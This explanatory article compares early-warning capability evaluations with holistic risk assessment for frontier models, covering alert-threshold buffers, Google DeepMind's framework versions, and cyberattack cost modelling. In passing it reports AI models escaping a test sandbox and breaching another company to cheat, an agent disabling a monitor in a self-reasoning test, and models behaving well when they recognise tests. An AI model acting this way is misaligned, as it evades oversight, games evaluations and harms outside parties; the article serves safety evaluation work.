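# Early-warning evaluations for dangerous AI capabilities compared with holistic risk assessment

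## What are early-warning evaluations and holistic risk assessments?

AI developers use early-warning evaluations and holistic risk assessments to judge whether a new model could cause severe harm. An early-warning evaluation tests how close a model is to a dangerous ability, such as carrying out a major cyberattack, so that developers are alerted before the model gains it. A holistic risk assessment is a broader review of which harms are possible, the model's abilities relevant to each one, how well the safeguards work, and whether the remaining risk is low enough to accept.

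With Gemini 4 Argon, announced on September 30, 2026, Google had to consider both whether the model was close to having a dangerous capability and whether, given everything it knew, it could release the model. According to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026), Google withheld the model from the public at first. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* that the first users were a select group of trusted cyber defenders, who got it without the usual guardrails. The model's underlying ability was the same for every user, so a test of that ability had one answer, but the answer to the release question was yes for the defenders and not yet for everyone else.

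### Basic terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of ability at the time. Gemini 4 Argon was one at its launch. Companies define the term differently. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the rules that Google's AI laboratory applies to severe risks, compares a model with other Google models, so a "frontier" model could be less capable than a competitor's.

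A threat model is a step-by-step account of how a model could lead to a particular harm, and through whom. For its safety report on the earlier Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind studied several past high-impact cyberattacks, worked with experts to estimate what each step cost, and asked how far AI could bring those costs down. It also matters who the attacker is, because attackers start with different resources. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares those resources to a ladder with some rungs already in place, and treats AI as a source of missing rungs. A model can explain uranium enrichment but cannot supply centrifuges, so the explanation does little for a lone amateur but may do more for a state that already has a civilian nuclear industry.

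Developers use threat models to set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model could cause or enable severe harm if the developer took no precautions. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels (CCLs) and defines them as the minimum abilities a model would need to follow one of the main foreseeable paths to severe harm. For example, a model reaches the CCL for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats when it gives actors with low to medium resources enough help to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. In April 2026 the company added lower thresholds, called Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), for harm that is significant but not severe.

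The help in that example is called uplift, which is how much better a person does at a task with the model than without it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, a brief from an industry body, describes the usual way to measure it. One group gets the model, a second group gets only web search, and both attempt steps in a task such as synthesizing a pathogen.

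How much a model helps non-experts, known as uplift, depends heavily on the task, so an uplift figure means little unless the task is specified. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for viral recovery, a laboratory procedure that yields live virus, compared with people who had only the internet. (If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, this would mean about 34% of the AI group did.) But in a laboratory trial with 153 participants, models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether people completed a multi-stage task. The models in these studies helped people more with writing a plan than with carrying one out.

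Elicitation is testers' effort to draw out a model's full ability. To find out whether a model can find flaws in software, a tester might give it a tool for running code, plenty of computing time and some extra training, because a determined attacker could do the same. If elicitation is weak, the test underestimates the model's ability.

Propensity is what a model tends to do, while capability is what it is able to do. The two don't always match. An obedient model may help a criminal, and a harmless one may break rules to be useful. They can also combine. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment and compromised systems at another AI company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. CSIS interprets the incident as a combination of dangerous capability and misalignment. The models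 needed capability to find and exploit the security flaws, and their propensity led them to use that skill against an outside company, which OpenAI had not intended.

Inherent risk is the risk a model would pose without safeguards, and residual risk is the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. For example, a model that could coach a novice through most of a cyberattack has high inherent risk. Its residual risk may be low if it refuses nearly all such requests and monitoring catches most of the people who get around the refusals. That holds only while the safeguards stay in place, and someone who stole the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) might be able to remove the safeguards.

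Finally, a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For the coaching model, the argument might be that skilled testers rarely got past the safeguards, the release covers only a few customers, and there have been few attempts to misuse comparable models, so this release adds little to the likelihood of an attack. Reviewers can then dispute each step instead of arguing about a general impression of safety.

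### The 2023 proposal

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar et al., May 2023) set out a plan for testing models for dangerous properties. Its 21 authors came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, and several universities and nonprofits. Developers already tested their models for bias, toxicity and truthfulness. The paper proposed adding tests aimed at harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or comparable disruption to society.

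These tests would be of two kinds. Dangerous-capability evaluations would measure what a model could do in nine areas, including cyber-offense, deception, weapons acquisition and "self-proliferation", which means escaping a developer's systems and continuing to run elsewhere. Alignment evaluations would measure propensity, for example whether a model pursues goals that nobody gave it or resists shutdown. Shevlane and colleagues expected alignment tests to be harder to build, because a model has to behave well in a very wide range of settings, and because a chatbot's statement that it does not mind being switched off is poor evidence of what it would do if it had a real chance to prevent the shutdown.

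The warning was to come partly from weaker models. Before a large training run, a developer would test its previous models and some smaller experimental ones, and try to forecast how the new model would score. It would repeat the tests at intervals during training, and delay or pause the run if the results were worrying enough. The tests were also meant to vary widely in difficulty, so that researchers could follow a model's progress toward a danger threshold. Shevlane (2023) presented the paper on DeepMind's website under the title *An early warning system for novel AI risks*, which emphasises this early-warning role.

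From the start, the paper treated test results as evidence for a wider judgment. In its scheme, evaluations feed into a risk assessment, which informs decisions about training, deployment, security and what to tell outsiders. Before release, a "deployment risk assessment" would consider whether the model is safe to deploy and which guardrails it needs. The paper's rule of thumb is to treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it is misaligned. A developer could still release such a model, but would need very strong controls against misuse and very strong assurance about the model's behavior, neither of which a capability test provides.

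Shevlane and colleagues also concluded that evaluation is necessary but not sufficient, because tests can miss dangers. Some risks depend on the world outside the model, such as the tools it may acquire later or how resilient society is. It is hard to anticipate every route to disaster. Abilities can also go unnoticed. GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step could significantly raise its performance. A model that recognizes a test could behave well on purpose, and people may trust a good result too much and release a risky model.

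The 2023 "early warning system" included tests of alignment, but the term now has a narrower meaning. In the glossary that Google DeepMind published in 2026, an early-warning evaluation measures only dangerous capabilities. The company considers propensity later, when it weighs the residual risk from a model that might act against its operators. The tests therefore cover less of what a developer needs to know when deciding whether to release a model.

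### DeepMind's 2025 statement

Google DeepMind published the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and the third on September 22, 2025. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), the announcement of the third version, describes how the company builds on its "core early-warning evaluations" to conduct holistic assessments. These involve systematically identifying risks, comprehensively analyzing what the model can do, and explicitly determining whether the risk is acceptable.

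Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), released the same day, shows where the tests fit:

- **Identification.** The company picks out the domains in which severe harm seems most likely, and develops specific scenarios for each. In 2025 these were chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and the use of AI to speed up AI research.
- **Analysis.** Early-warning evaluations are central here. They come with alert thresholds, which the company sets so as to get notice before its next assessment is due. It also considers outside evaluations, evidence from monitoring after release, and information that does not concern the model itself.
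- **Acceptance.** The company determines whether the model has reached a CCL or will reach one, and if so, whether it needs further safeguards to bring the risk down to an acceptable level.

The 2026 version divides the same work into five steps. More than one organization has used the basic sequence. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had used the same three headings a month earlier in a template for safety frameworks. The template drew primarily on the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

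An early-warning evaluation is one part of a holistic assessment, though published reports use these labels a little less consistently. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses each risk domain against the CCLs, but has separate "Holistic Assessment" sections for only two risks, AI-driven research and loss of control. The research section's two main findings are that there is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, and that some components of the work are becoming automated while humans remain involved. A yes-or-no answer about a threshold would not show the second finding.

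A holistic risk assessment also usually takes longer than an early-warning evaluation. Anthropic (2025) set an evidence cutoff of August 20 for a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4, and finalized the report 67 days later, on October 26. An internal team and METR reviewed it. A developer can rerun an automated test on each new version of a model, though a trial with human participants is slower than an automated test.

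| | Early-warning evaluation | Holistic risk assessment |
|---|---|---|
| **Question asked** | How close is the model to a capability threshold? | Given everything known, is the risk of this use or release acceptable? |
| **Object examined** | The model's dangerous abilities, under particular threat models | The model's abilities and propensities, its safeguards, its likely users and the conditions of release |
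| **Output** | A score or finding, with an alert if the model is close | A reasoned judgment, and a decision to proceed, add safeguards, restrict access or hold back |
| **Time needed** | Short for automated tests; longer for trials with people | Often weeks or months; 67 days from evidence cutoff to final text in Anthropic's pilot |
| **Who judges** | The developer's evaluators, with outside experts in some cases | A governance body inside the company, sometimes with outside review |

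People disagree about how much weight each should carry, and nesting one within the other doesn't settle this. Under Google DeepMind's 2026 rules, a model that reaches none of the thresholds counts as an acceptable risk for further development and release, at least for the harms the Framework covers. The capability findings almost entirely determine the decision for such a model, so a mistake in them directly affects it. Once a model reaches a threshold, the decision depends on how well the safeguards hold up, how large the release is, and what other public models already offer. The company acknowledges that its assessments in these cases will often be partly subjective.

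For a small, low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers, Google DeepMind may rely on a wider judgment of risk instead of the full capability assessment. Its governance function must find the residual risk acceptable even if the model has reached a threshold.

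## How does an early-warning evaluation raise an alert?

An early-warning evaluation raises an alert when a model's results reach a level the developer has set below the dangerous one. The distance between the two levels is the safety buffer. It has to be wide enough that a model that triggers no alert in one round of tests can't become dangerous before the next round.

### From a threat model to a score

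Suppose a developer worries that its model could help a criminal group with ordinary computer skills cut off a region's electricity. (This example and its numbers are invented.) In its threat model, the developer breaks the attack into steps. The group has to get into the power company's office network, get from there to the machines that control the supply, disrupt those machines, and stay hidden until it finishes.

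For each step, the developer asks what the group could do without the model. Criminals already write convincing fake emails, so a model that can write them adds little. But if the group couldn't get from the office network to the control machines on its own, a model that can find a way would give it an ability it lacks, and the developer needs to test for that ability.

Testers can't attack a real power company, so they use tasks that stand in for the attack. For hacking, a common choice is the "capture the flag" challenge, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately flawed computer system and retrieves a hidden piece of text. These challenges are safe to run and simple to score, but they can be easier than a real attack because the solver knows there is a flaw to find. In *Dangerous Capability Evals*, a talk about Google DeepMind's tests, Phuong (2024) called such challenges toy examples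 designed mainly for entertainment and training.

The next stage is elicitation, in which Google DeepMind tries to match what an attacker could build by giving the model enough computing time and suitable "scaffolding", which is software that lets a model use tools and work through a long task. For AI research, the company may also look at how much its own research has sped up, because it doesn't expect outsiders to put much more effort into speeding up AI research than it does itself. Google still reports on these stages separately. Its account of Gemini 4 Argon's cyber risks has one section each on threat models, the assessment against the CCL, and elicitation.

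The tests produce a score, such as the percentage of tasks that the model completed. If the score is below the alert threshold, the developer carries on until the next test. If the score reaches the threshold, the developer examines more closely how near the model is to the dangerous level and draws up a response plan, which usually means adding safeguards. Later models go through the same process. Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) wrote in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* that Google DeepMind would run its tests often enough to "have notice before that threshold is reached", where "that threshold" means the dangerous level.

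### Where the alert threshold has to be

Suppose the tests give a score out of 100, and the developer believes a model becomes dangerous at 80. An alert set at 80 could come too late, because a model that scored 79 could pass 80 within days while the next test was months away. So the developer has to set the alert below 80.

How far to lower the alert depends first on how fast scores are rising. If they rise by 3 points a month and the next assessment is 4 months away, a model could gain 12 points by then, which lowers the alert to 68. The developer also has to allow for the elicitation gap, the difference between what the testers got out of the model and what a determined attacker could get. If that gap is 5 points, the alert drops to 63. Scores are also imprecise: the same model may do a little better on other tasks of the same kind, or on a second attempt. A 5-point margin for this error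 lowers the alert to 58.

**alert threshold = capability threshold − (growth rate × time to next assessment) − elicitation gap − error margin**

**58 = 80 − (3 × 4) − 5 − 5**

We can check the result with a model that scores 57, which is too low to raise an alert. In an attacker's hands, its real level could be as high as 67. Four months later, when the developer is due to test it again, that level could have reached 79, just short of the dangerous level.

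If growth doubles to 6 points a month, the model could gain 24 points between tests, and the alert has to drop to 46. Testing every two months instead would keep the expected gain at 12 points and the alert at 58. Google DeepMind may run its tests more often or adjust the alert thresholds if progress is too fast for the safety buffer. More frequent testing takes more staff time, while a lower alert threshold leads to more false alarms. For example, a model whose true level was 46 would set off an alert at 46, even though at 6 points a month it would need almost six months to reach 80.

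A buffer of this size guarantees an alert but doesn't leave much time to act on it. In the example, the model that scored 57 reaches 79 by the next test, so the alert comes with one point to spare, which is about ten days' growth. If the safeguards take three months to build, the developer must either have them ready in advance or subtract another 9 points, which lowers the alert threshold to 49.

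Google DeepMind's frameworks describe the buffer in words, without a formula. The formula given here works only if growth is steady, the danger can be measured on a single scale, and the developer knows where the capability threshold is.

Growth may not be steady. A new generation of models can raise scores by 15 points at once, which would make an average of 3 points a month a poor guide. Developers can instead track progress against the computing power used in training rather than against time. In METR's template for safety frameworks, the developer forecasts how much training compute its models would need to exceed the thresholds. This helps with planned increases in scale, but it may miss gains from better tools or from training methods that use less compute.

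A single scale can also mislead, because the attack on the power company takes several abilities. A model might score 75 at finding software flaws and 30 at staying hidden, for an average of about 52, which is below the alert threshold. That average would be reassuring for amateur attackers who need help with both, but much less so for attackers who already know how to stay hidden.

The location of the threshold is probably the weakest of the three assumptions. Nobody has observed a model score 80 and then cause a blackout, so the figure of 80 is a judgment. In version 2 of its Framework, Google DeepMind acknowledged that it was unclear how far its CCLs would translate into real-world harm. Phuong described the link between her team's tests and the threat models as very rough. If the dangerous level is 65, a model could score 57 without triggering an alert and already be above that level.

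### How Google DeepMind's wording changed

Google DeepMind has published four versions of its Frontier Safety Framework. Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, reported that version 3.1 was still the newest in September 2026. The basic alert mechanism is the same in all four versions, but the company has changed when it tests, what can count as an alert, and what may happen after one.

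| Version | When the company tests | What the alert depends on | What a response plan may include, besides safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** (May 2024) | Every sixfold increase in effective compute and every 3 months of fine-tuning | A "pass" on a set of tests | A hold on deployment or development, or more precise tests |
| **2** (February 2025) | Regularly, and when a model may be an exceptional advance | An alert threshold on a set of tests | A possible hold; extra assessments if the model is far from the CCL |
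| **3** (September 2025) | Before the first external release, and again after a material gain in ability | As in version 2, but for AI research possibly the company's own rate of progress | Extra assessments if the model is far from the CCL |
| **3.1** (April 2026) | Before the first external release, and again if a gain could undermine the case that the risk is acceptable | Test results, expert assessments and other information | A new alert threshold, if the model is far from the CCL and the risk is acceptable |

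Version 1 was the closest to the formula. Effective compute combines model size, the amount of training data, computing power and improvements in algorithms into a single measure. By Google DeepMind's rough estimate, a sixfold increase in effective compute means a model about 2 to 2.5 times as large. The company wanted tests that it was confident a model would pass before the model came within one testing interval of a CCL. A pass was worrying because it meant the model could do the dangerous task. The buffer was therefore one interval wide, and the document gave the intended length of an interval.

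In version 2, Google DeepMind dropped the fixed intervals and promised to test its most powerful models "regularly". This gave it more freedom to test when there was something new to test. But outsiders no longer know the time between tests, so they can't work out whether the buffer is wide enough.

Google DeepMind also stopped basing the alert only on test scores. In version 2, the alert depended on a set of evaluations. In version 3, the company made an exception for AI research, where the alert could depend on how much AI was speeding up the company's own work. Since version 3.1, the alert for any CCL may draw on expert assessment as well as test results.

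An expert can notice that a model failed a task because of a broken tool, or that a test has become too easy to reveal anything. But an expert assessment leaves more room for disagreement about whether the model has reached the threshold than a score the company fixed in advance. Outsiders would also find it harder to tell whether an alert should have gone off.

In the glossary to version 3.1, Google DeepMind describes alert thresholds as "marginally earlier" than the CCLs. A small margin suits slow progress or frequent tests. In the invented example, though, the buffer is 22 points wide, more than a quarter of the distance from 80 to zero, and it widens to 34 when growth doubles. Google DeepMind sets no alert thresholds for its lower thresholds, the TCLs, but it does use early-warning evaluations to see how close a model is to them.

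### What an alert triggers

When a model reaches an alert threshold, as some Gemini models have, the first steps are the same in versions 2 and 3.1. The company assesses how close the model is to the CCL, analyzes the risk with internal and outside experts, and draws up a response plan. Most plans center on security measures, which protect the model's weights from theft, and deployment measures, such as monitoring, which make the released model harder to misuse.

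The versions differ on what happens if those safeguards may not be enough. Under version 2, Google DeepMind could put deployment, or even further development, on hold until it had adequate safeguards. Version 1 was firmer. If a model reached the alert before its safeguards were ready, the company would either impose a hold or take other steps to keep the model from reaching a CCL unprotected. Version 3.1's section on response plans doesn't mention a hold.

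Under version 3.1, an alert alone does not hold up a model's release, because a model below every CCL and TCL counts as an acceptable risk. Once a model reaches a CCL, Google DeepMind releases it outside the company only after its governance function finds the residual risk acceptable. For misuse risks, this review doesn't apply to internal use or further development.

Since version 3.1, the company has been allowed to change the alert threshold if it judges that the risks remain acceptable and that the model is still "distant" from the CCL. Version 3.1 gives no figure for "distant".

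Such a change can be reasonable. Suppose a model scores 60 in the example, two points over the alert. The testers spend several more weeks trying to raise its score, gain only one point, and conclude that an attacker could add at most one more. This shrinks the elicitation gap from 5 points to 1, so the alert should move to 62, which is above the model's new score of 61.

But a company under pressure to release a model might make the same change for worse reasons. In *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) list motivated reasoning among the obstacles to effective testing. People dismiss the first warnings as false positives and then work to justify doing so, especially when a deadline is close. A reviewer could guard against this by asking which part of the calculation changed and what evidence changed it. In the example, the elicitation gap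 changed, and the evidence was that several weeks of extra work barely raised the score.

Other developers have tied warnings more directly to restrictions. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a July 2025 report from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, uses "yellow lines" as early-warning indicators and "red lines" as thresholds that no model should cross. The lines create three zones. A model in the green zone is suitable for routine release with continuous monitoring. A model in the yellow zone needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If a model is in the red zone, the developer should suspend development, deployment or both.

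The laboratory tested 18 models from Chinese, American and European developers, and none crossed a red line. None crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research either. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation, and a few reasoning models reached it for self-replication or for deception and scheming. For biological and chemical risks, the laboratory could not rule out that most models belonged in the yellow zone.

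A yellow line differs slightly from an alert threshold. The laboratory bases a yellow line on a concrete scenario that could contribute to an unacceptable outcome, whereas Google DeepMind bases an alert threshold on how soon a model might reach a CCL. Faster progress would be a reason to lower an alert threshold, but it would not change the scenario behind a yellow line.

### Which new versions need a full assessment?

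Developers often update a model several times after its release, and fully assessing every version would be slow and expensive. Google DeepMind therefore uses lighter tests to decide which versions need a full assessment. It usually runs them after a round of post-training, the stage that follows a model's initial large training run and refines its skills and behavior.

Google DeepMind looks at where the new version came from, its size, the kinds of input and output it handles, and its results on general benchmarks. It may also run short versions of the early-warning evaluations to confirm that the model is still below the thresholds. It does a full assessment only if the new version has meaningful new abilities or performs materially better, and the company believes this gain could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. Under version 3, the gain alone was enough. The second condition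 saves work on updates that are better at, say, translation, but the company has to judge whether a gain matters for safety before it has done the full assessment.

The company compares each new version with the last one that had a full assessment. This matters because small gains add up. If testers compared each version only with the one before it, they might dismiss five 3-point gains in a row as minor, and the model could go from 57 to 72 without a full assessment.

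Under these rules, the buffer has to cover the largest gain that the lighter tests might miss, rather than the growth expected between scheduled tests. If the lighter tests reliably detect any gain of more than 6 points in the dangerous ability, 6 points can replace the 12 in the formula. General benchmarks alone may not be that reliable, since extra training on computer security could make a model much better at hacking while barely changing its overall results. The short early-warning tests are useful because they measure the dangerous ability directly.

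### Early attempts to predict when an alert would come

A pass-or-fail test gives no warning before a model passes it. In 2024, Google DeepMind researchers tried to find out how close a model was to succeeding at tasks it still failed. Dragan and colleagues described this work as exploring mechanisms for a future early warning system.

The tests covered four areas, as Phuong explained in her talk:

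- **Cybersecurity.** A Gemini-based agent tried to solve three sets of capture-the-flag challenges without human help.
- **Persuasion.** Volunteers talked to a model that tried to win their trust, manipulate them covertly, keep up a web of lies, or openly argue them into acting against their own interests.
- **Self-proliferation.** The agent tried the kinds of task that it would need to keep itself running, such as setting up a Bitcoin address, building a product that people would pay for, and training simple machine-learning models.
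- **Self-reasoning.** The agent had to work out something about its own situation. In one task it had to write an angry email containing a swear word while a monitor blocked swear words, so it could succeed only if it noticed the monitor and disabled it.

Gemini 1.5 Pro came two or three months after Gemini 1.0 Ultra and scored about 20% higher on most of the tests and 10% higher on some of the persuasion measures. The team then worked deliberately on elicitation and, within a few weeks, raised scores on existing models by roughly another 30%, a bigger improvement than the new model had brought. For a developer setting an alert threshold at the time, this meant that the elicitation gap could be larger than the growth between tests, so a buffer for growth alone would have been too small.

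Phuong said that none of the tests was yet "at threshold", meaning hard enough that success would justify drastic action. The cybersecurity set, for example, had many easy challenges and some harder ones, but none that were very difficult. A high score on such a set shows that the test is too easy for the model, but not how close the model is to the dangerous level.

The researchers combined three measurements to predict when a model would succeed at a task. They split long tasks into smaller ones and estimated the chance of completing the whole from the results on the parts. If a task has five independent steps and the model completes each one 60% of the time, it will complete the whole task about 8% of the time (0.6⁵). Ten attempts at the whole task have about a 45% chance of producing no successes, but the results for the separate steps show that the model is getting close.

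In the second approach, a person helped the agent by choosing the best of several options it proposed. When the agent still failed, a person solved the task, and the researchers measured how likely the agent would have been to take the same actions.

The team expressed the results in bits, the standard unit of information. Choosing one of 8 options takes 3 bits, because 8 is 2 × 2 × 2. If a model needs a person to choose among 8 options at each of 10 points in a task, it needs 30 bits of help. A model that solves the task alone needs none. Suppose three successive models need 30, 20 and 10 bits. All three fail the task, so a pass-or-fail test would show no progress, but the trend suggests that the next model may succeed if progress stays steady. Phuong said that there was very little work on measuring this "time to trigger".

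The researchers also asked superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, when frontier models would reach certain critical capability levels. In late 2023, the forecasters predicted 2025 or 2027 for some of these levels. These forecasts are independent of test scores, so they can help check a trend line.

### How testing effort affects detection

A test can miss an ability completely, perhaps because nobody wrote a task that called for it. The buffer formula doesn't account for this, because it assumes that tests are only slightly inaccurate. Bova and colleagues modeled this problem mathematically to study how much testing a developer needs and where to concentrate it.

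They place dangers on a scale from 0 to 10 and give the tests a "sensitivity" at each level, which is the rate at which they detect that an AI system has reached it. The estimate of a system's danger is the highest level that any test detects. The researchers assume that tests never detect an ability that isn't there, so the estimate can be too low but never too high. If the sensitivity is constant, the chance that the tests have missed the crossing of a threshold is:

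**chance of a miss = e^(−sensitivity × distance past the threshold)**

Here e is about 2.718. The chance of a miss shrinks as the system moves further past the threshold, because more of the tests can then detect it.

Bova and colleagues compare a strong and a weak testing program, with the danger threshold at level 5. Their results correspond to sensitivities of about 2 for the strong program and 0.5 for the weak one. If systems advance by one level per time step, the strong program detects the crossing after 0.5 steps on average and the weak one after 1.5. Even the weak program has only about an 8% chance (e^−2.5) of having missed the crossing by level 10.

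The results change if the developer has few tests for the most severe dangers. Suppose the sensitivity of both programs falls to 0.1 above level 6. The strong program misses the crossing about 10% of the time, because its high sensitivity for one level past the threshold is usually enough to detect it. The weak program now misses it about 40% of the time. If the danger threshold is above the point where sensitivity drops, both programs miss the crossing more than 80% of the time.

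The same equation shows why an early alert needs good tests below the threshold. If the alert is set at level 3, two levels below the danger, the strong program has a 98% chance of having raised it by the time a system reaches level 5, but the weak program has only a 63% chance. Setting the alert at a lower level gives the tests more opportunities to detect progress, but it helps much less if there are few tests between the alert level and the dangerous level.

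The main result is that developers should divide their effort between tests near models' current level of ability and tests for more severe dangers. If they work only on the first kind, their estimates fall further behind as models improve. Developers who test only for one distant threshold can't see the trend toward it, and may cut back on testing because nothing seems to be happening.

Competition makes this balance harder to keep. In one simulation, developers invest heavily in tests at first, then cut back as pressure to release new systems grows. The early tests keep the estimates accurate for a while, so the danger seems well understood. Then the systems become too advanced for the tests, and the estimates fall far behind the actual danger just after it passes the threshold.

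These numbers are illustrations. Bova and colleagues looked at published evaluations by METR and by Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, and concluded that the sensitivity of real tests is hard to work out. Their model is therefore more useful for comparing testing plans than for calculating a company's chance of missing a danger. It still gives developers a reason to start building tests early. A developer that delays has less time to build its tests and less information about how fast the danger is growing, so it needs to spend more to have even a moderate chance of detecting the crossing.

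## What does a holistic risk assessment examine that capability tests do not?

A capability test measures what a model can do. A holistic risk assessment also examines who might misuse the model, how much it would help them, what obstacles they would face and how much damage they could cause.

In version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind divides risk assessment into five steps: risk identification, inherent risk assessment, mitigation, residual risk assessment and risk acceptance. Early-warning evaluations belong to the second step. The other steps rely mostly on other kinds of evidence.

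### The five steps for a cyberattack

Imagine that a developer has trained a model that is good at computer security and wants to know whether it can release it.

The developer first identifies what harms are possible. Google DeepMind does this using its internal lists of risks, its own experts and outside research. It also considers the model's abilities, propensities and affordances (the tools and access it has). A model reaches the company's Critical Capability Level (CCL) for cyberattacks if it helps with high-impact attacks enough to cause severe additional expected harm. Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability, so a 1% chance of $10 billion in damage counts as $100 million.

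The second step, inherent risk assessment, covers the risk a model would pose without safeguards. Early-warning evaluations give the most direct evidence of whether the model has reached a threshold. Google DeepMind also considers other evidence, such as signs that people have misused released models. If a gang had used an earlier model to write ransomware, that would be relevant, even though it wouldn't change the new model's test scores.

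In the third step, mitigation, the developer protects the model's weights from theft and makes the released model harder to misuse. For a model at the cyber CCL, Google DeepMind recommends "Security Level 2+", which covers threats from insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. The company recognizes that states might also want such a model, but it considers stricter security probably unwarranted because it would slow innovation, and because defenders could automate their own work and society could adapt after a theft. This reasoning depends on how fast defenders would respond, which a test of the model can't measure.

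Safeguards on the released model can include training it to refuse harmful requests, monitoring its use, suspending accounts and verifying users' identities. The developer also has to decide what counts as harmful help. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Gemini 3 Pro may discuss defensive coding or analyze publicly known flaws, but an answer that gives concrete help with an attack breaks the company's rule.

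The fourth step is residual risk assessment, in which the developer tests how well the safeguards work. Google DeepMind simulates break-ins to test its own security and has people try to get past the model's safeguards. The results mean little unless the developer also considers the scale of the release. If the safeguards stop 99% of harmful requests, the number that get through rises from about 10 to about 1,000 as harmful requests increase from 1,000 to 100,000.

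Google DeepMind considers how large and how public the release is, and how often people have tried to misuse comparable models. It may also look at what other public models can do. If a competitor's model is just as capable and has weaker safeguards, an attacker gains little from the new one. It also considers whether the model could become more capable after the assessment, for example because someone builds better tools for it.

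In the last step, risk acceptance, the company decides whether the remaining risk is low enough, which requires a standard as well as evidence.

A model's propensities are central to misalignment risk, where the concern is that the model itself might undermine its operators. They matter less for cyber misuse, because a human attacker supplies the bad intentions. Under version 3.1, a model with enough stealth and awareness of its situation to reach the TCL for misalignment can still pose an acceptable risk if the company judges it very unlikely to have the propensities that would make it dangerous.

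The company makes these decisions separately for each kind of risk. In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a member of the research organization GovAI welcomed the clearer five-step process but wanted more detail on how the company would assess a model's overall risk.

### How can a developer find harms that aren't on its list?

A developer that runs the same ten tests on every model learns how those ten abilities are changing, but not whether the model has a dangerous ability that the tests don't cover. Assessors can look for such abilities through systematic risk identification, which involves breaking the problem into parts and combining them. This can reveal scenarios that nobody had suggested.

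One approach is to list the possible attackers, targets and methods, and go through the combinations. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) does this for cyberattacks, using five levels of attacker, from hobbyists to the most capable states, and four groups of targets, such as critical infrastructure. This gives 20 attacker-target pairs before counting methods of attack.

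The researchers then removed near-duplicates, unrealistic combinations (such as hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure) and attacks where they expected AI to make little difference. They favored attacks that had been common. This left nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that starts from the AI system instead of from known attacks. Assessors examine the system's capabilities, domain knowledge and affordances, and the areas of life it could affect. They consider how these combine, and what could go wrong because of the system's weaknesses as well as its strengths. They also reason both from the system to possible harms and from harms back to the system.

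For example, an assessor might start from the loss of a hospital's patient records and work back to possible causes. A criminal could use the model to break in, or the model could delete the records by mistake while repairing a security flaw. A test of hacking skill would help assess the first scenario but not the second.

A search like this can produce more scenarios than anyone can study, so assessors have to narrow them down and may discard the surprising ones. Murray and colleagues favored attacks that had been common in the past, which made their list less likely to include a new kind of attack. They acknowledge that completely novel AI-enabled attacks would require a different approach. Google DeepMind says which sources it uses to identify risks, but its Framework doesn't give a procedure for combining them. This makes it hard for outsiders to judge how likely the company is to notice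 a severe harm outside the areas it already tracks.

### What does each phase of an attack cost?

Once a developer has its scenarios, it needs to estimate how much the model would change them. Google DeepMind does this for cyberattacks by looking at their cost, as it did for Gemini 3 Pro. It chose more than ten of the highest-impact attacks of the previous 15 years, including ransomware, espionage and attacks on national infrastructure. It split each attack into seven phases, asked one or two experts per attack for cost estimates, and estimated how much of each phase AI could foreseeably automate.

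*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) describes more fully how such estimates work. Ten of Google's offensive security experts, who attack systems to find weaknesses, estimated what it would take to repeat 13 real attacks, including the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid. They assumed that a Google security specialist of average skill would do the work without AI.

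For each phase, they estimated ranges for the days of work and for other expenses, such as hardware. A second expert reviewed each case. The researchers then converted the working time into dollars, using a salary of $500,000, and called a phase a bottleneck if it made up at least 10% of the total.

The table shows the average results next to an invented attack that costs 100 units.

| Phase | What the attacker does | Average share of cost, 13 real attacks | Invented cost without AI | Invented cost with AI |
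|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reconnaissance** | Studies the target | 19% | 10 | 10 |
| **Weaponization** | Builds the malicious software | 36% | 40 | 20 |
| **Delivery** | Gets the software to the target | 8% | 10 | 10 |
| **Exploitation** | Uses a flaw to break in | 10% | 20 | 10 |
| **Installation** | Secures a lasting foothold | 3% | 5 | 5 |
| **Command and control** | Directs the software from outside | 6% | 5 | 5 |
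| **Actions on objectives** | Steals, encrypts or destroys data | 18% | 10 | 10 |
| **Total** | | 100% | 100 | 70 |

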